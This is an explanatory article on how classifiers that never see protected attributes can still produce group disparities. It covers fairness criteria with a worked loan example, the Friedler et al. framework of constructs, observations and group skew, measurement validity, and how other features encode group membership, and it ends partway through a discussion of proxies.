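# How Biased Measurement and Selection Create Group Disparities in Classifiers That Never See Protected Attributes

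## Classifiers, fairness criteria and what leaving out group membership does

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using recorded information about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and employers to screen job applications. Many classifiers are built by machine learning, in which a program searches past cases for patterns that link people's records to what later happened.

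The law in many countries restricts decisions based on race, sex and similar characteristics, but deleting those characteristics from the data protects people much less than one would expect. A classifier with no access to anyone's race can still refuse one racial group far more often than another, and more of its mistakes can harm that group. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how this happens and how to measure it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests in similar terms since the 1960s.

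A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions must not or should not depend on. A group is all the people who share a value of that attribute. A classifier is blind if its inputs do not include the protected attribute.

### From features to decisions

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The features are the facts it holds on each applicant, such as income or length of credit history. The recorded label, written Y, is the outcome in the bank's files, with 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. Files can be wrong, so the label may differ from the true outcome, written Y*, but we assume for now that the two agree. The classifier uses the features to compute a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of repayment, and approves everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold.

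Suppose also that the bank once lent to 100 applicants from each of two groups as an experiment, so it knows how all 200 loans ended. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses a single feature, the length of the credit history, and a threshold of 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Credit history | Score | Decision | Group 1, repaid | Group 1, defaulted | Group 2, repaid | Group 2, defaulted |
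|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | Refuse | 6 | 24 | 13 | 52 |
| Medium | 0.6 | Approve | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Long | 0.9 | Approve | 36 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Medium and long together | | Approve | 54 | 16 | 27 | 8 |
| Everyone | | | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Here, repayment is the positive outcome and approval is the positive decision. A confusion table counts the cases in each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. Group 1 has 54 true positives (approved and repay), 16 false positives (approved but default), 6 false negatives (refused but would repay) and 24 true negatives (refused and would default). The counts for group 2, in the same order, are 27, 8, 13 and 52.

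Four rates can be calculated from these counts. The base rate, which is the share of a group with the positive outcome, is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves, so each is calculated among people with the same outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repay, so it is calculated among people who received the same decision.

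In criminal justice the convention is usually the opposite, because the positive outcome is a new offence. A false positive is then a person wrongly marked as dangerous, whereas at the bank it is a loan that goes bad. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

### Five criteria

Demographic parity holds when every group receives the positive decision at the same rate. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the decision and A is group membership. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this statistical parity and describes it as the people who receive a classification having the same demographics as the population. The bank approves 70% of group 1 and 35% of group 2, so its decisions violate demographic parity.

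Whether that failure matters is debatable. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. At this bank, a perfect predictor would approve 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2. The paper adds that a lender could satisfy the criterion by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. In favor of demographic parity, Mitchell and colleagues note that it needs no outcome data, which makes it attractive to anyone who suspects that the recorded outcomes are inaccurate for one of the groups.

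Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity as an alternative. It requires equal true positive rates, meaning that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group. The bank approves 54 of the 60 repayers in group 1 (90%) and 27 of the 40 in group 2 (67.5%). A creditworthy applicant therefore has almost a one-in-three chance of refusal in group 2, compared with one in ten in group 1. Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal false positive rates. The bank approves 16 of the 40 non-repayers in group 1 (40%) and 8 of the 60 in group 2 (about 13%), so it violates this requirement too. Both kinds of error favor group 1, which gets more of the undeserved loans and fewer of the undeserved refusals.

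Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. In group 1, 54 of the 70 approved applicants repay, and in group 2, 27 of the 35 do. Both rates are 77%, so the bank meets this criterion.

It also satisfies calibration within groups, which *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines for scores rather than decisions. The criterion requires that, in each group separately, a share s of the people with score s have the positive outcome. At a score of 0.2, 6 of 30 people repay in group 1 and 13 of 65 in group 2, which is a fifth in both. The scores 0.6 and 0.9 also meet the condition. A loan officer can therefore read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of repayment, whichever group the applicant comes from.

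A score that is calibrated within groups can still fail the similar criterion of predictive parity at a given threshold, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Predictive parity pools everyone above the threshold, and the mix of scores among them can differ between groups. Suppose ten of group 2's long credit histories had been medium ones. Group 2 would then have 25 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.9, of whom 15 and 9 repay. The score would still be calibrated, but group 2's positive predictive value would drop to 24 of 35, or 69%.

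Calibration also doesn't prove good faith. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit record. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

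Each criterion is either met or not. A metric, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses the term, measures how far a criterion is from being met. At the bank, the gap is 35 percentage points for demographic parity and 22.5 for equal opportunity. The bank meets two criteria and fails three. Although its numbers are invented, unequal base rates put some of the criteria in conflict for any classifier that makes mistakes.

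### What a blind classifier learns

The bank did not use group membership to set its scores. It pooled all 200 applicants, found that 19 of the 95 with short histories had repaid, and set their score at 0.2. It calculated the other two scores the same way.

The score with the smallest average squared error is r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average recorded label among people whose features X take the value x. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues compare it to a statistical lookup table with one entry for each combination of features. Real datasets have too few examples to fill in every entry, so practical methods approximate the table. If all errors are equally bad, the best threshold for the score is one half, which gives the fewest errors. If some errors are worse than others, the best threshold changes. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a threshold for detaining a defendant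 that equals the cost of detention divided by the benefit of a prevented crime.

The score r(x) does not depend on group, but its average differs between groups because the groups differ in how often each value of x occurs. The average for group a is the sum over x of P(X = x | A = a) · r(x). For group 1 this is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, and for group 2 it is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40. The whole gap in approvals arises because 65 people in group 2 have short histories and only 30 in group 1 do. Kleinberg and colleagues build their general model on the same pattern, with a scoring rule that has no access to group and people whose chance of a positive outcome depends only on their features. They note that the rule can still show bias between the groups. Adding group to the bank's inputs would not change any score, so removing it cannot have helped anyone.

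Blindness does make a difference when people with the same features have different outcomes depending on their group. Of the 45 applicants with medium histories, 27 repaid. If those 27 were instead 21 of the 30 in group 1 and 6 of the 15 in group 2, the blind score would still be 0.6, the average of the two groups' repayment rates, 0.7 and 0.4, weighted by each group's share of the people with that history. The score would be too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, so it would no longer be calibrated within groups.

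Corbett-Davies and Goel found this pattern in COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, less than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. Because the score ignores sex, it overstates women's risk of reoffending. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

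Leaving out group membership can even hurt everybody. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives an example in which one feature counts in favour of borrowers in one group and against borrowers in the other. A bank that knows each borrower's group lends to half the members of each. A bank that doesn't know can use only the average over both groups, so it can't tell good borrowers from bad and finds lending too risky.

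Leaving out group membership is known as fairness through unawareness, treatment parity or anti-classification. Formally, it requires that two people with identical unprotected features get identical decisions. Unlike the five criteria above, which constrain the results, it constrains the inputs. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the 2018 paper, similarly divides fairness definitions into those that limit disparities and those that limit the influence of protected characteristics on decisions.

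Recent writers mostly agree that unawareness is not enough. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says that it reduces explicit bias but calls it "generally insufficient". *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends a first round of training on all the variables, including sensitive ones. That advice is more debatable, since the law may forbid it and adding the sensitive variables sometimes changes nothing, as in the bank example.

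A blind score is an average of recorded labels, taken over people with the same recorded features, among those who made it into the records. Group differences can enter at each point, by four routes:

- Other features, such as a postcode, can reveal group membership, so that the classifier treats groups differently without ever receiving the attribute.
- A feature can measure the quality behind it less accurately in one group, or err in a particular direction there, so that the same entry means different things for different people.
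- The label can record the wrong outcome more often for one group, as when arrests stand in for offences and the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.
- Past decisions can determine whose outcomes the data contain, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the people to whom it lent.

### Disparity, unfairness and two kinds of bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups. Calling it unfair is a further step, which needs reasons that the measurement does not supply.

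Some disparities between groups are due to chance. If a bank approved half of the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor looked at ten people from each, the number of approvals would differ by three or more in about one audit out of four. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard metrics with fixed cut-offs often flag differences in small groups that are essentially chance, while they miss real ones in large groups. One familiar cut-off is the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Ferrara proposes replacing fixed cut-offs with a statistical test that accounts for group size.

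Other disparities are real and may be justified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the requirement shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress the second reason, since the same disparity would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma. Conversely, groups can face different rules and still have equal approval rates. Ferrara describes models that produce this result by favouring a group through one feature and penalising it through another.

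Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Baumann treats the choice among fairness criteria as normative, because each criterion reflects a view of which inequalities are acceptable. Someone who thinks the bank owes equal treatment to everyone who will repay has a complaint against it, but someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for everyone does not.

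"Bias" has a similar double meaning. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Arrest records that overstate offending in a heavily policed group are statistically biased. Measuring crime perfectly would remove that bias, but the figures would still reflect whatever injustices shaped people's lives and society's choices about what to define as a crime.

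The two call for different responses, but the bank cannot tell from its table which one it is dealing with. Group 2's short credit histories might be accurate, the result of banks refusing to serve its members for decades. Or they might be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues mention immigrant communities whose members borrowed and repaid outside the banks, so their records understate how reliably they paid. Both explanations can produce the same counts in every cell. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no test using only the joint distribution of outcome, prediction and group can distinguish certain situations that call for different intuitive judgements of fairness. To decide between the two explanations, the bank needs to know how the records were produced.

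## From constructs to recorded data: the formal account of group skew

The bank's table could not show whether group 2's short credit histories were accurate, because any distortion would have happened earlier, when facts about people were recorded. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes that earlier step mathematically. In its framework, a construct is a quality that a decision is meant to be based on, such as ability or reliability. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so decisions rely on records that stand in for it. The framework compares how much the records distort differences between groups with how much they distort differences within each group.

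### Three spaces

A metric space is a set of things with a distance between each pair. The construct space contains people, and the distance between two people is how much they differ in the qualities that matter for the task. The observed space contains their records. The decision space contains the possible outcomes, such as admission and refusal, or a predicted grade.

In college admissions, intelligence belongs to the construct space and an IQ score to the observed space. An employer who wants to know how well applicants understand a job may record their years of experience instead. Turning people into records can add random noise, blend several qualities into one number, leave a quality out, or bring in something irrelevant.

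Ideally, decisions would depend directly on constructs. A classifier, blind or not, has only the records.

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants with an ability of at least 70. Two groups of equal size apply, and ability is spread evenly from 50 to 90 in both, so half of each group qualifies. The college uses a test that measures group 1 correctly but scores everyone in group 2 ten points too low. It admits all applicants who score 70 or more, without looking at their group. Half of group 1 gets in, but only a quarter of group 2. The college rejects an applicant from group 2 with an ability of 78, who scores 68, but admits one from group 1 with an ability of 71.

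### Measuring the distortion

The simplest measure is distortion, the largest change a mapping makes to the distance between any two people. If f maps people to records, its distortion is the smallest ρ such that |d(p, q) − d(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ for every pair p and q. The college's test has a distortion of 10, because two equally able applicants from different groups end up ten points apart. Distortion measures only the worst case, so one badly marked paper could produce the same figure, and the figure doesn't show whether the errors depend on group.

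To compare whole groups, Friedler and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. This is the average distance that one group's values must move, under the most efficient plan, to match the other group's distribution. The two groups are 0 apart in ability, because their ability distributions are identical, and 10 apart in test scores, because every score in one group must move ten points.

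This works only if both heaps lie on the same scale. Ability and test scores may have different units, and a construct may have several dimensions where the record has one. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance gets around this by comparing distances with distances. It matches the members of one space with the members of the other, takes two matched pairs at a time, and checks how far apart their members are in each space. The distance is half the average discrepancy under the best possible matching:

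GW(X, Y) = ½ · min over matchings of the average of |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|

Here x is matched with y, and x′ with y′. The University of Washington's 2020 lecture notes on the framework, *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, describe the resulting distance as roughly a comparison of shapes. Two sets with the same internal distances have a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of zero, wherever they lie.

### Group skew

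Group skew uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance twice. The first time, each group counts as a single point, and the distance between two groups is their Wasserstein distance. With k groups, this gives k points in the construct space and k points in the observed space. The between-group distance B is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between these two small spaces, divided by the number of pairs of groups, k(k − 1)/2. The second time, the calculation compares each group's members in one space with the same group's members in the other. The within-group distance W is the average of these k results. Group skew is the ratio:

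σ = B / W

Friedler and colleagues divide by W to measure how much groups are distorted relative to one another, so that a change of units that stretches every distance equally does not count as bias. They liken the ratio to the analysis of variance, a standard statistical method that compares variation between groups with variation within them.

For the college's test, B is 2.5. Two applicants drawn at random belong to the same group half the time, and the distance between their groups is then 0 in both spaces. Otherwise, the distance is 0 in ability but 10 in test scores. The average discrepancy is therefore 5, and half of that is 2.5. There is only one pair of groups, so the last division changes nothing. W is zero because the test shifts everyone in group 2 by the same amount, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The skew is undefined because it would be 2.5 divided by zero.

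To avoid this, Friedler and colleagues shift every point at random by up to a small amount δ before calculating the two distances. This adds an amount on the order of δ to both B and W, so the ratio exists. They consider a zero denominator unlikely, although a constant penalty for one group is about the simplest bias a test could have. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of δ. For the same test and applicants, if W is about δ, the college's skew is roughly 25 when δ is 0.1 and roughly 2.5 when δ is 1.

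The same ratio, applied to different pairs of spaces, gives three definitions. Each uses a threshold t for how much skew is too much.

- Structural bias is group skew above t between the construct space and the observed space, so it arises in the making of the records.
- Direct discrimination is group skew above t between the observed space and the decision space, so it arises in the decision rule.
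- Non-discrimination means that group skew between the construct space and the decision space, across the whole process, is at most t.

If the college uses each test score as its prediction of ability, all the skew comes from the test. Adding ten points to every score in group 2 would make the predictions match ability, but it would also create skew between records and decisions, which the framework calls direct discrimination. The college would also need to know who belongs to group 2, and a blind classifier doesn't have that information.

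Group skew has two limitations that follow from its definition. Distances have no direction, so it doesn't show which group a test harms. If group 1 were really ten points more able but group 2 scored ten points higher on the test, the distance between the groups would be 10 in both spaces and B would be zero. Group skew also depends on the number of groups. If the college divided each of its two groups into five equal subgroups without changing anyone's score, the average discrepancy would stay the same, but there would be 45 pairs of groups and B would fall from 2.5 to about 0.06. Group skew is therefore more useful for defining terms than for auditing a real system.

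### Two assumptions about what the records show

Nobody can calculate structural bias from the records alone, because the construct space cannot be observed. Friedler and colleagues therefore state two assumptions that people make about that space, which they call axioms.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that some mapping from the construct space to the observed space has a distortion of at most ε, a small number such as 0.01. At the college, this would mean that some combination of test scores and school grades ranks and spaces applicants almost exactly as their true ability does. The assumption allows for ordinary random noise, which standard statistical methods handle, as long as the noise doesn't depend on group.

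"We're all equal" is the assumption that, in the construct space, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is less than some small ε. Individuals can differ by any amount, but each group has nearly the same distribution of ability. The assumption does not cover how good the records are.

The axiom that groups are alike has two readings. The first is that the groups really are alike, so any large gap in the records is a measurement error. The second is that the groups may differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as bad local schools, and the decision should treat them as if they were alike. The mathematics is the same for both, and Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for the two. But different evidence would count against each reading. If a better test still found a gap, that would be evidence against the first but not the second, which is a view about what the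 college owes its applicants.

Which assumption is plausible also depends on what the college is trying to measure. If it wants students with high achievement on the day they apply, it may reasonably trust its test. If it wants those with the greatest potential at birth, it has less reason to trust the scores, because they also reflect eighteen years of unequal schooling. A college that sees admissions as a way to even out class differences has in effect chosen the "we're all equal" assumption. Friedler and colleagues connect these choices to the economist John Roemer's work on equality of opportunity, in which people disagree about the age when individuals become responsible for their own efforts.

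The two assumptions can both hold if the groups are equally able and the test is accurate, in which case the scores show no gap. They conflict once the recorded data differ between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. Structural bias does not imply that the groups are equal, since a biased test can widen an existing gap.

### What each assumption guarantees

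Friedler and colleagues reserve the word "fairness" for the treatment of individuals. A mapping from constructs to decisions is (ε, ε′)-fair if every two people within ε of each other in the construct space receive decisions within ε′ of each other. It places no requirement on people who are far apart. The definition follows the idea in *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork and colleagues, that similar people should receive similar treatment.

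A mechanism is a rule that turns records into decisions. Friedler and colleagues require it to use every available decision at least once, which rules out refusing everybody. An individual fairness mechanism has low distortion, meaning it approximately preserves the distances between people's records. A group fairness mechanism gives any two groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, as measured by Wasserstein distance. Demographic parity is the most familiar example of group fairness.

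Their first theorem is that, under "what you see is what you get", an individual fairness mechanism guarantees fairness. The proof consists of adding up the errors. Suppose two applicants differ by 3 points in ability, the test changes distances by at most 1, and the mechanism changes them by at most 2. The applicants' scores are then at most 4 apart and their decisions at most 6 apart. In general, ε′ is ε plus the two distortions.

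This guarantee does not extend to yes/no decisions. A second theorem shows that when the decisions are separate categories, no mechanism that uses more than one of them can be fair in this sense, even if the records are accurate. The reason is that there must be a boundary between yes and no. If the cut-off is 70, applicants who score 69.99 and 70.01 are almost identical, yet the college refuses one and admits the other, and those decisions are as far apart as possible. The argument only works if there are people on opposite sides of the boundary who are arbitrarily close together. If nobody scored between 65 and 75, the cut-off would separate only people who were clearly different.

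Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing probabilities of admission. A lottery could give the first applicant a 49.9% chance and the second a 50.1% chance. Similar applicants would then have similar chances, although one might still get in and the other not. Colleges and banks that use fixed cut-offs don't have this option, so for them the first theorem applies to the score but not to the final decision.

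By the third theorem, a group fairness mechanism guarantees non-discrimination under "we're all equal", with a skew of at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where ε and ε′ limit the distance between groups in the construct and decision spaces, respectively. If the groups are close together in both spaces, the distances between them cannot have changed much from one to the other, so B is small. In the proof, smoothing is supposed to keep W above δ, but random shifts of up to δ can change the average distance by less than δ, so the bound is only approximate.

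The theorem makes no assumption about how the records were produced. If the groups are equally able, equal decisions across groups undo a test's effect on the distance between them, however biased the test was. The guarantee covers only the groups as wholes, so a college that admitted the most able half of group 1 and a random half of group 2 would satisfy it.

### Why one mechanism cannot serve both worldviews

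Suppose the college sees a ten-point gap in test scores but doesn't know what caused it. If the scores are accurate, a group fairness mechanism has to give different decisions to equally able applicants from different groups, which is unfair in the individual sense. If the groups are equally able, an individual fairness mechanism preserves the ten-point error and passes it on to the decisions, which is discrimination. Because the records are identical in both situations, a mechanism that uses only records must treat them the same way and will be wrong in one of them.

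Friedler and colleagues also consider a mixed case, in which the groups really differ and the test exaggerates the difference. For example, group 1 might be 4 points ahead in ability and 10 points ahead on the test. An individual fairness mechanism keeps the 10-point gap, which puts group 2 6 points further behind than it should be. A group fairness mechanism closes the gap, so group 1 loses its real 4-point lead. Between constructs and decisions, B is 1.5 for the first mechanism and 1 for the second, so neither reproduces the real difference. Each theorem holds only under its own axiom, and both axioms are false in this case.

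In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) accepts that the worldviews conflict but denies that individual and group fairness do. A college might conclude that hardship lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. A college that believes its data are biased could therefore still practice individual fairness, using an adjusted measure of similarity. The result of Friedler and colleagues depends on their decision to measure similarity by distance between the raw records, and Binns is right that treating similar people alike doesn't require this. But the college must still decide how large the adjustment should be, and assuming "we're all equal" settles that only by attributing the whole gap to bias.

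### Between and beyond the two axioms

Several later writers treat the axioms as the ends of a scale. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, consider both unlikely to hold in practice and propose a family of intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how strongly the data are biased against a group. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of methods for ranking people, also call the axioms extremes. They find that many methods fall between the two, and that some include a setting that moves gradually from one to the other.

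The truth may lie outside that scale. Binns notes that a group that already does better than others in the data might do better still if the data were accurate. Or a group that looks less qualified might be more qualified than everyone else after allowing for bias, which Binns calls "What You See is the Opposite of What You Get". Closing the gap would then not go far enough. Group skew might not reveal this case either, since B is zero when the true gap is the same size as the observed one but in the opposite direction.

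Yeom and Tschantz find the Gromov–Wasserstein distance hard to compute and reason about, so they also replace group skew with a simpler measure, disparity amplification. For yes/no outcomes, a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in positive decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. At the college, half the applicants in each group are qualified, so the gap in the construct is zero. Admission rates differ by 25 percentage points, so the college amplifies the disparity. If only a quarter of group 2 had been qualified, the same admission rates would not have amplified the disparity.

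This measure needs no smoothing term, and its arithmetic is simple. It still does not capture direction and requires a figure for the construct that nobody has. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that testing for disparity amplification is often impossible. They use it to show which assumptions would justify which fairness criterion, and they advise investigating a failed test rather than having an algorithm correct the failure automatically.

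The most hostile critics, Poe and El Mestari (2023), object in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that structural bias and non-discrimination depend on unknowable spaces and merely assumed mappings. They add that decision-makers often want something specific and recordable, such as whether a borrower defaults, rather than an abstract quality like creditworthiness. They also complain that the definitions imitate legal terms. They argue that what the framework calls direct discrimination is only statistical inaccuracy in how a model represents its own data, which ordinary machine learning already tries to remove.

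Some of this is persuasive. When a bank cares only about defaults and records them correctly, its recorded outcome is the one it cares about. Its features can still misdescribe people, as incomplete credit histories do. The complaint about terminology is also fair, though the reason Poe and El Mestari give is doubtful. Adding ten points to group 2's scores makes the college's predictions more accurate but still counts as direct discrimination. The framework's term matches neither the legal meaning nor statistical inaccuracy.

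Group skew measures how distances change from one space to another, so it is a mistake to equate it with a difference between groups. If two groups really differ by ten points and an accurate test measures them, the between-group distance is zero. In their experiments, Poe and El Mestari use the term "group skew" for a different quantity, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them in a single dataset. Of their three invented datasets, the one in which both groups have the same 50% chance of a good outcome has the highest value. Their results therefore provide little evidence about group skew as Friedler and colleagues defined it.

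The criticism that constructs are unknowable is harder to answer, but it applies equally to anyone who trusts the data. A college that takes test scores at face value, for example, assumes that they reflect ability. A construct can also be the best current account of what matters for a task, open to revision as people learn more, rather than a timeless ideal.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian published a revised account, *The impossibility of fairness*, in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. It has four spaces instead of three because it distinguishes constructs from observations for outcomes as well as features. As Poe and El Mestari describe it, frugality is a construct feature, observed as a debt-to-credit ratio, and creditworthiness is a construct decision, observed as loan default. This is an improvement because the three-space version makes it hard to tell a biased test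 from a biased record of who succeeded at college. With four spaces, a college can trust its applicants' test scores and doubt its graduation records, or the other way round, and it has to defend the two assumptions separately.

### Testing the link with reliability and validity

A college can use evidence to help choose an axiom, because psychologists and other social scientists have long measured things they cannot see and have developed ways to check the results. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply these methods to algorithms. They describe any link between a construct and data as a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the unseen quality produces the recorded numbers. They argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and the data.

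Their simplest example is height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + e. If the errors average out to zero, the average of repeated measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, but men do so more often and by more. The error therefore depends on gender, and averaging many reports would not remove it.

Construct reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar measurements. The most relevant form here is test–retest reliability, which means that the measurement stays the same when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A value-added model, which rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores, gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that much in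 a year, so the model was probably also measuring something else.

A reliable measurement can still have a constant bias. The college's test could give each applicant in group 2 the same score every time, but ten points too low. Construct validity covers this problem because it concerns whether measurements mean what people take them to mean. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
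|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Judged by income, a chief executive has a higher socioeconomic status than a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Income misses the status of an artist with a large fortune and low earnings. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that have already proved valid? | A value-added model gave a low score to a teacher whom the principal, colleagues and parents all praised. |
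| Discriminant | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | A status measure that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it does not include? | Status should help to predict what people buy. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | People with lower status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes do not fit the pattern. |
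| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depend on value-added scores teach to the test. |

Applying these checks to each group separately can provide evidence about structural bias. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT functioned differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. The college could check predictive validity by comparing students from both groups who had the same test score. If the test lowers every score in group 2 by ten points, students from that group who scored 70 should do about as well in their courses as students from group 1 who scored 80. A comparison of this kind revealed the error in a medical score that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

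Such evidence will seldom show that a measure is entirely valid or entirely invalid. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree, which fits the intermediate worldviews better than either "what you see is what you get" or "we're all equal". If a college found signs that measurement error accounted for four points of a ten-point gap, it would have grounds for a partial correction, which neither axiom would justify.

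Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, and similarity between people is one of their examples. This is a problem for Friedler and colleagues, who assume that the construct space already contains the correct distance between any two people. One admissions officer may think two applicants with equal grades are alike, while another may think the one who also worked nights to support a family is the stronger candidate. No test can settle this kind of disagreement, because the officers could agree on every fact about both applicants and still differ on the distance between them.

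When people do agree on the construct, a check against another measure is only as reliable as that measure. Course grades could have the same bias as the admissions test, in which case the two would appear to confirm each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two criminal risk tools that both count arrests as crimes will probably agree, but their agreement gives no information about offences that never led to an arrest.

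## How other features reveal group membership

A bank that deletes group membership from its files usually keeps enough other information to reconstruct it. In the invented loan data, short credit histories are more common in group 2. Someone who guessed each person's group from the length of their credit history alone would be right about 135 of the 200 people. Real files can hold hundreds of such features, which together can identify groups much more reliably than any one of them. This is called redundant encoding, because other columns still contain the information in the deleted one.

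### How weak clues add up

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. The bank's credit histories have an AUC of 0.675 for group membership.

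Most features reveal much less. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the group averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the two curves overlap almost completely and the AUC is about 0.56. For bell curves of equal spread, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

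If we add n features of this kind that vary independently within each group, the gap between the group averages becomes n times as large. The standard deviation becomes only √n times as large, because each person's random highs and lows partly cancel out. The gap is therefore 0.2√n standard deviations.

| Independent features | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Correct guesses, groups of equal size |
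|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 98% |

These figures depend heavily on the features being independent, but postcode, rent and choice of supermarket partly repeat the same information. If every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, 100 features would reach an AUC of only about 0.67, and thousands more would barely raise it. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how much a dataset reveals about group membership, since features of different kinds add more information than many similar ones.

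Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that different kinds of clues in job applications combine to reveal group membership. They created 100 résumés without names for jobs advertised in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked language models to infer each applicant's gender and ethnicity, and graded the answers by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

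One model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an F1 of 0.47 for gender without any of these details, about what guessing would give, and listing languages did not change that. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. For ethnicity, languages alone raised the F1 from 0.13 to about 0.97. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the models.

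A classifier is trained to predict the recorded label from combinations of features. If group membership would help predict that label, a combination that tracks group will help too, and the classifier will tend to learn it. Redundant encoding can therefore affect predictions even if the classifier never explicitly infers anyone's group.

### Four meanings of "proxy"

People often call a revealing feature a proxy, but they mean different things by it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys the definitions and finds that they variously depend on statistical association, cause and effect, or intention. Four meanings are especially easy to confuse:

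- The feature is correlated with group membership.
- Group membership helps to cause the feature.
- The feature is useful for prediction only because it tracks group membership.
- Someone chose the feature in order to discriminate.

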